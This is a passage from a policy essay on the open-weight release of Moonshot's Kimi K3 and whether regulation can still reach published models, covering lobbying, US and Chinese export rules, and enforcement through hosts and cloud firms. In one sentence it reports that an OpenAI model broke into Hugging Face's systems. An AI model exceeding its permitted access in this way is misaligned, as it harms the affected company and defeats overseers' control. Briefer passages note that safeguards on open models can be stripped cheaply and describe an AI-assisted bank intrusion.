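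Although the threat to Moonshot was two days old, the letter never mentions the company or China, which made it easier to sign. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the number of backers doubled from 25 to 50 within a day, with OpenAI and Google among the additions, and had passed 230 by September. The later list also includes Mistral and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and that Google also develops its own open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run them. Others were already using Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that DoorDash sends some internal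 tasks to Kimi, and that SpaceX bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built a model on a version of Kimi.

Nearly 200 American start-ups made a more direct request, urging the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Losing these cheaper models would have raised their costs. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese ministry's reply of 27 July, quickly cited the start-ups as evidence that American industry opposed sanctions.

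OpenAI and Anthropic had the opposite interest, because cheap open models put pressure on their prices. An Axios source close to the administration claimed that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, according to Uren. The New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter, according to The Decoder. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. His denial covers only himself and only a ban, so the Times report could still be right.

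OpenAI's two positions are compatible in principle. A company can oppose broad limits on open weights and still want limits on Chinese competitors, and the letter's general wording allowed both. But OpenAI gave up little by taking the public position, while the limits it reportedly sought in private would have removed some of its cheapest competition. The lobbying is a reason to be sceptical of the companies' arguments on both sides of the dispute, but it is not evidence about why Moonshot published K3.

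### What Washington did

Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American AI developers. Officials reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban. An August framework for reviewing new models before release was voluntary and excluded American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

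By November, officials still had not restricted or punished any Chinese developer over its models, according to a Reuters story carried by the Hindustan Times. They were discussing a much milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Three people familiar with the plan said it was meant to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Congress had gone further only on the government's own use of Chinese AI. Before K3 came out, for instance, it had ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

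The administration did act that month, but on chips. On 16 November it required overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify who uses their advanced American chips. It also required extra licences for chip sales to five countries, including Thailand and Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A week later the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and several firms linked to Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba denied any diversion.

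These measures partly address Kratsios's complaint about the chips in Thailand. They can make Moonshot's next model more expensive to train, but they don't affect existing copies of K3.

### Why Washington held back

Officials were reluctant to act even before there were any K3 weights to copy. In June they shelved an approved blacklisting of DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing. On 20 July, a week before the release, Axios reported that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead of an outright ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The relationship with Beijing still mattered in November, when President Trump left for Asia on the day of the new chip rule, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year during a fragile trade truce. The release cannot explain the restraint that came before it, but a wish to protect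 the truce explains the restraint both before and after.

Industry pressure probably helped. The letter of 24 July cannot have caused the administration's support for open weights, which Kratsios had already expressed on 22 July. But the officials who discussed disclosure in November were worried about angering industry as well as Beijing, and by then hundreds of companies had made their view known. If OpenAI and Anthropic did lobby for restrictions, they had not obtained any. The companies that sell or use open models had more success, perhaps because they were asking an administration already wary of regulation to do nothing.

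K3 also gave officials less cause for alarm than its rankings suggested. On 23 July the British and American government AI testing institutes reported that it performed significantly below other frontier models in cybersecurity. If it had matched the best of them, a ban on security grounds would have been much easier to justify.

K3's release explains little about why American officials held back. Sanctions, liability for hosts and disclosure rules would all have worked to some degree after publication. None of the officials whose reasons reporters have described said they held back because K3 was already in circulation. Sharma argues that a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, but that argument would apply to any open-weight model.

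Open weights could more plausibly have influenced Washington through entrenchment. American firms came to rely on cheap Chinese models from several developers over many releases, then objected to restrictions. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese. K3 added to this dependence, but Cursor and DoorDash were using Kimi models before it existed.

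### Beijing's draft export rules

The government that could have stopped K3's release was China's, and it proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would require a licence to export the weights of a model that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). K3 is one of four Chinese models that exceed the size limit. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg account in The Straits Times, describes the draft more narrowly, with the size and ranking limits applying to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as data whose leak might endanger national security or social stability.

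The ministry said it wanted to stop hostile groups from misusing Chinese AI against critical infrastructure. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it does not cover K3's weights. This exclusion is the clearest legal benefit Moonshot got from publishing in July. If it had waited until late October, it would probably have had to register the release.

That benefit looks small, though. The draft promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. Registration became compulsory at once, before the rest of the rule was final, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to state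 television said companies could carry on as usual. Thorbecke's newspaper column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is leaving the models available while making clear that it can cut them off.

The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish quickly, because a model released before the rule takes effect may never need a licence. ChinaTalk noticed this incentive within days. On 5 November, TechNode reported that Moonshot had published its new flagship model (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The ministry was still taking comments on the draft, with a deadline of 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

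On timing alone, K3.1 Pro is more likely than K3 to have been released to beat a rule, because this time Moonshot could read the draft before publishing the model. There is no evidence, however, that the company hurried. If K3.1 Pro falls within the draft's limits, the interim system already required Moonshot to register it, so publishing early would have avoided only the need for a licence that Beijing had indicated it would grant readily.

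## The argument that released models make regulation pointless

A developer's motive for releasing a model does not determine whether regulation comes too late. No one can recall the copies of Kimi K3, whether or not Moonshot released the model to defeat a rule.

People who think it is too late to regulate open-weight models often use a stock metaphor. Shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, Polonis (2026) wrote that once "that genie is out of the bottle" the model would be on hard drives everywhere. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an article on an investment firm's website, uses the cat out of the bag. Neither metaphor explains which rule has become useless, or why.

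### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. A ban would therefore fail to keep the model from the people the ban targets.
3. Models that are already out, or that will soon come from elsewhere, are enough to cause the harms the rule targets.
4. A rule would therefore burden only people who obey the law, so governments should not make one.

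Few writers use all four premises. Jeremy Howard comes closest in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which responded to a white paper proposing safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He called the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective". He applied the first two premises to models that developers want to keep private, arguing that the files are so easy to copy that people will get them through theft, bribery or blackmail. For the third, he argued that anyone shut out could train a comparable model for about $100 million, which even the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford. He thought limits on computing power would fail too, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet. In his view, the rules would therefore leave a few companies, governments and thieves with the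 strongest models, and everyone else with a restricted service.

Some of Howard's argument has dated. He feared that the EU AI Act might in effect ban open-source foundation models, but the final law gave them an exemption. Leading models now cost several times his estimate. But developers now give away models far stronger than those he wrote about, so an outsider has less need to steal or train one.

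*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes a shorter version of the argument, by the AI reporter Tony Peng, in order to dispute it. Peng says that people share published weights "globally in minutes", and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. He uses every premise except the one about substitutes. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, applies the same three premises to trade policy. He argues that trying to keep weights from China when they are already all over the world would deny Chinese laboratories little and would hinder safety research and cheap cyber defence.

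Opponents of a ban can make their case without claiming that released weights cannot be recalled. In a July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues from the burden a ban would place on lawful users. He cites a survey in which nearly half the responding start-up founders used open-weight models to power their products. He also asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American firm had improved, and wants officials to regulate "conduct, not code". These objections would hold even if the police could delete every copy. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he has an interest in cheap models, though the survey figure does not depend on his opinion. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed by Xu and a co-author, similarly argues from education, innovation and competition.

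### Three conclusions that people run together

"It is too late" can mean that a particular model is beyond control, that a capability is beyond control, or that regulating AI is pointless in general. Each claim needs more support than the one before.

The claim about a particular model needs only the first two premises and is the easiest to defend, but it holds only for control over who has a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are intermediaries that a government can reach.

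Releasing a model puts a capability beyond control only if the released copies have that capability. K3 lagged other frontier models in cybersecurity, so its release did not put the best models' hacking skills beyond control, even if it did so for ordinary programming skills. Anyone who says "the capability is out" has to name the capability and the model, because the answer may differ between writing phishing emails and finding unknown flaws in software.

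The spread of a model's weights does not show that AI regulation in general is pointless. For that to be true, rules on models that nobody has trained yet, chips, laboratory security and the use of AI in hospitals would all have to be pointless too. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier AI development altogether and sees no need to ban open weights to do it. danielms worries about AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, but argues that current open models are not capable enough for that and that people outside the leading labs lack the computing power to attempt it. A person could therefore accept that every model now in circulation is beyond control and still support one of the strictest rules anyone has proposed.

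Hardly anyone defends the general claim in full. Howard's sentence about pointlessness comes closest, but the same essay recommends regulating risky applications, requiring disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing places such as chemical laboratories. Even David Sacks, who argued for light regulation, wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way", Axios reported. Most often, speakers leave the impression that the general claim is true by proving something about one model and then talking about "AI" as a whole.

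### Why the same fact leads to opposite conclusions

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics who said his company wanted the government to ban open models. Anthropic had become the most prominent company missing from the industry letter in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

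Like Peng, he starts from the fact that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He also agrees with Peng about a ban on American companies using Chinese models, which he says would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He concludes that the time to act is before publication. Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing them. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

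Irreversibility supports this inference, within limits. A government that can correct a mistake later loses little by allowing a release and watching what happens. If it cannot correct the mistake, waiting has some value, provided that the government learns something in the meantime that could change its decision. It would learn nothing from a test that every model passes or that no open model can pass.

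Howard had already raised a version of that problem, arguing that because anyone can retrain an open model for any purpose, it can never offer the guarantees of a closed service, and a rule that demands them amounts to a ban. Amodei's proposal might amount to one. Masnick (2026) claimed in a headline on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei would use the tests to determine whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions research on training methods that might make them safer. A fair test would have to examine a model with its safeguards removed. Most models might well pass, since they can do little serious harm even without safeguards.

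Amodei says his proposal would also require global testing and that "even the CCP would need to be on board", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has an interest in it too. If he is wrong, the premise about substitutes would still apply in another form, since a country that tested its own models would still face untested ones from abroad.

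The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, of protecting its business. Sacks's version, reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), is that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Amodei's rejection of a ban on business use counts somewhat against the accusation, because the ban would have helped Anthropic directly. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, though a rich company can afford it more easily than a small one.

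Others without Anthropic's stake in the conclusion draw the same inference. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer could publish a more capable model once it had shown that the model was safe enough. Without progress on such a system, they write, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article on Chinese models, predicts that a rush to ban them will fail because a ban cannot recall downloaded weights. It recommends public testing, standards for the companies that host models, and measures to make the next Chinese model harder to build.

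In his newspaper column *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, India's chief economic adviser, Nageswaran, argues that no law can reach a file that has already spread, and that a ban would restrict honest users without stopping wrongdoers. But he doesn't think it is too late to prevent the use of released models in making biological weapons. In his view, most of the knowledge behind a pathogen is already in books, and what protected people was the difficulty of using it, which takes training, trial and error, and coordination. He argues that each capable model permanently lowers that barrier a little further, so the decision whether to release the next one still matters. He wants an international agreement on what nobody may release, and tighter control of the physical materials and laboratories that a weapon requires.

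This is consistent, because the fact that a release cannot be undone is a reason not to try to recall a model that has already been published and a reason to take care before publishing a new one.

The signatories of the industry letter that Microsoft hosts accept that a release cannot be reversed, but they do not base their argument on it. They oppose prohibition because of competition and the value of open models to defenders. Amodei, in his post, doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might soon help somebody make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is a factual question, and the irreversibility of release does not settle it. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es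 by a supporter of open weights, describes the disagreement as mainly about when the risks justify restricting a release.

### From imperfect enforcement to no rule

Even if the first two premises are largely right and a ban would miss many of the people it targets, concluding that the ban is not worth having takes a further step. In *Open Source and Regulation Are Both Dangerous*, ashrust writes that banning code "almost never works" and leads to partial enforcement, and treats partial enforcement as an objection in itself.

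MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that people say the same about guns, and that governments ban them anyway, which improves public safety. Laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material also fail to stop some offenders, and nobody concludes that those laws should be repealed. He expects that outlawing a dangerous model would push it into the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go.

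The comparison with guns is weak, because the police can seize a gun and every new one costs money to make. Copyright is a closer comparison, since a film is as easy to copy as a model. Copyright law has never ended piracy, but it has kept most businesses from selling pirated films. However, a studio can survive a thousand illegal copies, and for some uses of AI a single copy in the wrong hands might do unacceptable harm. MacCarthy's examples show that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it, but whether that holds for a rule on model weights depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

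If a harm grows with the number of people who commit it, partial enforcement helps roughly in proportion. A rule that deterred four in ten of the people who would otherwise use a model to make sexual deepfakes would spare many victims. Deterring four in ten amateurs achieves little if one skilled attacker is enough to cause a disaster, because the skilled attacker was never among them. Nageswaran's account of the danger suggests that partial enforcement would still help against biological weapons, even though they seem to be a case where one skilled attacker is enough. If models are dangerous because they help novices past steps that used to defeat them, a rule that makes a model harder for novices to find and run removes some of the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* cites the incompetence of most bioterrorists as a reason for comfort, and incompetent attackers are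 also more likely to give up when a model is hard to download.

The claim that a rule would burden "only" the law-abiding also conflicts with what its advocates say elsewhere. Howard predicts that licensing would concentrate AI in a few hands, and Stout that a ban would give a small group of American firms a legally protected advantage over competitors. Both effects require the restriction to work on a great many people. The claim could still hold if the restriction worked on honest people and failed on criminals, but fraudsters also use ordinary hosting services, and many would-be offenders are lazy. It is more plausible that a ban would restrict criminals too, but less than the law-abiding. A legislator would then have to weigh the harm it prevents against the burden on everyone else.

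Good substitutes reduce both the benefit and the burden of banning a model. If five other models are just as good, banning one will hardly inconvenience a criminal or a start-up, because either can switch to another. A ban becomes a serious burden on honest users when it covers all the good substitutes, but then it also obstructs criminals more. Advocates who say that a ban would be both futile and ruinous usually have two different bans in mind, a narrow one that would be futile and a broad one that would be ruinous.

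None of this shows that a ban would be wise. The burden on lawful users may be large, as the start-ups say, and a government could enforce a bad rule selectively to punish foreign competitors. These are objections to particular rules, and they are stronger against some rules than others.

### Facts of the developer's own making

Some people find the argument objectionable even where it is correct. If a developer chose to give up control of its model and now cites that loss of control as the reason not to regulate the model, it seems to be benefiting from its own act.

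In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or cut off customers' access, on request or in a crisis. The blogger thezvi supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2* and points out that open-weight models cannot have a kill switch. The bill covers only versions that companies host, so open-weight models are exempt from the duty to maintain one, which thezvi describes as "special treatment by virtue of being inherently unsafe in this way".

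Other areas of law do not reward people for making rules harder to enforce. A firm that shreds its accounts still faces an audit, and the shredding makes its position worse. But that firm already had a duty to keep its accounts. Developers who published weights were nearly always acting legally, and they had promised nobody that the models could be shut off. The complaint is therefore strongest against a developer that published weights to escape a duty it knew was coming.

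The usual reply is that policy has to start from the facts, however they arose. If a ban would do no good, the developer's bad faith does not change that, and the ban would mostly burden users who had no part in the decision to release the model.

A made-up case helps separate the two points. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models, and a parliament is about to vote on a rule against publishing such models. Alder posts its weights the night before the vote so that the rule will come too late. Birch supports the rule, but a thief steals its weights and posts them the same night. By the end of the week, a hundred thousand people have a copy of each.

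The reply is right about a ban on possessing the copies, which would have the same effect in both cases. It would stop the same number of offenders and cost the same to firms that had started to build on the models. If the ban is not worth having for Birch's model, it is not worth having for Alder's, and a parliament that banned only Alder's would be punishing users for what Alder intended.

Birch may owe the public better security. Alder has shown that it will use gaps in the law, which is a good reason to attach conditions to its next model. When Alder's lawyers tell the parliament that the rule has become pointless, members should seek independent advice. The lawyers may be right, but Alder worked to make the rule pointless and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

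If the parliament drops the whole rule, other developers will conclude that releasing a model on the eve of a vote works. They would not draw that lesson from the theft of Birch's files, though they might have less reason to guard their own if the parliament treated the theft as unimportant. A government that starts from the facts has to count developers' reactions among them. It can leave the hundred thousand copies alone and still apply the rule to everything published afterwards, including Alder's next model.

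Cody Wilson, who told his opponents to adjust their politics to the reality he had created, is a fair match for Alder, and Meta was in a position somewhat like Birch's after the first LLaMA leak. Mistral and Moonshot are harder to place because they published on purpose, but probably not to defeat a rule. They are more responsible than a theft victim for what people do with the copies, and they cannot fairly claim that the copies spread through no choice of their own.

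## What a ban on published weights could still reach

Those who argue that regulation comes too late assume that a ban would not keep a published model from the people it targets. Whether that is true depends on who those people are and how they get the model. Most users never handle the weights but use a product or service that runs on someone else's machines. A government that cannot recall the files can still give orders to the companies that provide these products and services.

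With a closed model, officials can restrict access through one company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, as Khawam recounts. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A similar letter to Moonshot would not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. To get even part of the same effect, officials would have to act at several chokepoints, each affecting different users.

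### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. Someone with a 100-megabit home connection could download them in about 35 hours and keep them on a two-terabyte hard drive. Running the model is much harder, because the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. On the day of the release, the chipmaker AMD (2026) published a working setup with eight of its data-centre processors. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running the model on sixteen Nvidia processors across two servers, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank.

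Equipment like this costs far more than a hobbyist can spend, although people can also rent it by the hour. Many people could therefore store K3, but few could run it without a data centre. A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could run it without any of the large hosts.

Smaller models can run outside data centres. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktops with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, Mint (2026) reports, though that hardware is still expensive. Google's Gemma 4 26B needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on one consumer graphics card, according to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU clouds support Kimi K2 and the latest open source LLMs*. The same home connection would download it in about twenty minutes. A ban enforced through data centres would miss nearly everyone who runs Gemma at home.

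K3 may not always be too large to run at home. The published files already store each weight in about four and a half bits. Compressing them to two bits per weight would shrink the model to roughly 700 gigabytes, which could fit in the memory of the two desktops that run Muse Spark Open, though the model would lose some quality.

### Hosting sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order could make it delete K3. The order would not bind ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba, and a European site would be subject to its own government's laws.

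People who think removal is hopeless often point to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The AI company Runway hosted the model on Hugging Face, then took the page down. A community account had a copy on the same site by 7 September 2024. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers another copy, bit-for-bit identical to Runway's file. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked on the site's forum in July 2025 why the original page no longer worked, another user recommended the community copy. That copy's download counter, on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, stood at 2.36 million that November.

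But Runway had only withdrawn its own page, and nothing obliged Hugging Face to remove other people's copies. A legal ban could make the host look for those copies too. The case shows that copies survive when the host tolerates them, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the host faced fines.

A host that did search would find some copies more easily than others. A filter that looked for the original file's digital fingerprint would catch the first file on Comfy-Org's page but miss the second, which somebody converted to a more compact number format and gave a new header. Staff could still find altered copies by name or description, or by comparing the weights, but that takes more work, and some uploaders would disguise their copies.

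*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. In one case, its staff justified removing a fine-tuned model of Xi singing by citing a licence condition on one of the model's components. Hugging Face redacted the record of the request. After journalists reported on the research, it restored part of the record and attributed the request to a rightsholder. A host can evidently remove a derivative as well as an original, but the public may not learn who asked for the removal.

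*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of people on the message board 4chan who make sexual images of others, has the best figures on how many models remain available after a host removes them. The study collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of which led to models whose publishers described them as sexually explicit. Of the explicit models, 98.7% were on a single public site that archives models removed elsewhere. Almost all of those had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and their original host had deleted 63% of them at least once. Roughly 900 deleted models were therefore still available.

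The researchers conclude that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models from being published. Their data support that advice, but they collected links that people were actively sharing, so the sample includes only models that survived. It does not measure how many people tried a dead link on Hugging Face and gave up. In the sample, almost the whole trade depended on one archive, which a government might be able to close, at least until somebody opened another.

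### Cloud and inference companies

Because few people can run K3 themselves, the companies that run it for others matter more to a ban than the sites that store it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the hosts of Chinese open models. The data company Databricks has separate terms for customers who use Moonshot's models. These American businesses have a lot to lose and would almost certainly obey a ban.

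K3's licence makes businesses that sell access to the model easier to restrict. Under the terms on the Moonshot AI page, such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. Under K2's licence, very large commercial users only had to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) notes. Webster and Xu call the new threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

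The agreements matter because existing American powers work by forbidding dealings with a company. The Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and the government can forbid Americans to do business with a sanctioned company. A host that downloaded free weights may not have had any dealings with the developer, but a host with a contract has. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, large American hosts could not sign the agreement that the licence requires, so selling K3 would also breach Moonshot's own terms. Congress could ban hosting K3 whether or not there was a contract, but officials could use the existing powers sooner.

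Some users would escape a ban. The licence does not require an agreement for internal use or for services that only relay requests to other hosts. A customer can also rent bare processors and run K3 on them, and the cloud company may never learn which model it is. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres makes some of them identify who uses advanced American chips, but identifying a customer does not identify the model. Foreign hosts could keep selling K3, and Americans with foreign accounts could keep using it.

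A ban would raise costs for customers who obey it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports from a congressional investigation that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) as Chinese ones. Uren adds that the investigators did not work out what it costs a company to host a model itself, so 30 is the top of the range for services bought from providers. A ban on K3 alone would cost customers much less, because they could switch to another open model.

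### Companies that have built on the model

Many companies use Chinese open models in their products, and Congress has examined three of these companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its coding model on Kimi. A government can compel firms like these through fines, audits and disclosure rules, sometimes without approaching them. Airbnb said it ran its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, so an order to those providers would be enough to enforce a ban on Airbnb's use.

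A firm that runs the weights on its own servers is harder to find, because it needs no agreement with Moonshot and appears in nobody's billing records. A ban would also have to define which derivatives it covers. It could cover every model built from K3's weights, but inspectors would then need to know where each product's model came from.

Such models become more entrenched as more companies build on them. The chairmen of two House committees made this entrenchment the focus of a joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November after a seven-month investigation. Their precedent is telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later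 had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think DJI's drones followed the same pattern and that AI models are following it now.

News coverage exaggerated one part of the warning. Smalley (2026) wrote in The Record article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the chairmen say this in their foreword about equipment such as Huawei's. They write that AI derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment, and that replacing them "can take months of work".

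A company that has adapted a model to its own data would plausibly need months to switch, since it would have to choose another model and repeat the adaptation. A company that sends ordinary requests to a hosted model could probably switch faster. Anysphere's behaviour suggests that even a heavily dependent firm can switch. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to. However, Anysphere has an unusual advantage, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

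Entrenchment makes a rule more expensive and increases the number of people who will lobby against it, but the Huawei precedent is evidence that it doesn't make a rule impossible. Congress acted even though it was years late, the equipment was in place all over the country, and removal was expensive.

Both are probably rising. Uren reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models, so its users are not typical of American business. But its figures omit every company that runs a model on its own machines, and the chairmen concede that much of this use is hard to track.

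The chairmen also regard the dependence as deliberate. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a combination of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If that is Beijing's strategy, it comes close to a fait accompli by entrenchment, but the chairmen describe its goal as market share and dependence and don't mention forestalling a particular American rule. The quoted description also comes from state researchers, not Moonshot, whose own staff gave commercial reasons.

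### Government buyers, payment firms and app stores

A government needs the least new power to restrict its own purchases. The Department of Homeland Security has already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to extend this ban to all Chinese-developed models and apply it to work on federal contracts and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for such models. Finally, they want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, because a contractor cannot exclude K3 from its software if it does not know K3 is there.

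Procurement rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but they may also change what other customers get. A supplier that has to remove K3 for one large customer may prefer to maintain a single version, as American software companies did under the encryption export rules. According to Outlook India, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security both told CNBC that procurement rules, together with published findings on security risks, would be more workable than an outright ban, which might run into free-speech protections.

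Payment companies can be stricter than regulators. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, though it also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The pressure worked because the site needed to take card payments, so it would not work on a volunteer who gives models away.

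App stores could do little to restrict K3. The model is too large to run on a phone, so apps that use it send requests to a server. Apple and Google could remove Moonshot's own app, but people could still use the service in a browser, and neither company can see which model other developers' apps use. App stores matter more for small models that run on the phone and for tools with one obvious purpose, such as undressing people in photographs.

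### Whether a ban drives a model underground

MacCarthy makes the most developed argument for a ban, even though everyone these measures miss has a copy or can get one. He wants developers of open and closed models to pass the same safety assessments and the government to ban dangerous models that fail, since the assessments would otherwise have no force, but he calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". He disputes that offenders could easily get a banned model, because they would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can bind all of these companies. He therefore expects a ban to push a dangerous model underground.

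MacCarthy's argument fits K3 better than most models because K3 needs so much hardware. It fits Gemma badly, and Muse Spark Open falls somewhere between. Meta has published Muse Spark Open through four large download services, and at least seven companies sell access to it, but a buyer with two desktops needs none of them after the first download. For models of that size, the argument depends mostly on the hosting sites, and the models on 4chan suggest that people with a strong motive get around them.

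MacCarthy concedes part of the objection that bad actors abroad would still get the files. He thinks the real enforcement problem is foreign facilities, companies and customers that American law cannot easily reach. He hopes to solve it through cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child pornography networks and scam centres. Chinese cooperation would help a great deal with ModelScope and Chinese cloud companies, but the Chinese government wants its open models to spread abroad, and cooperation could not recover downloaded copies.

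One case in the chairmen's foreword illustrates how serious the foreign problem is. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran partly on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on DeepSeek's weights would not have hindered the attacker.

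The second case is Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI. It was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List when it released a model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and the chairmen write that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The listing did not stop the company from training the model or anyone from downloading it.

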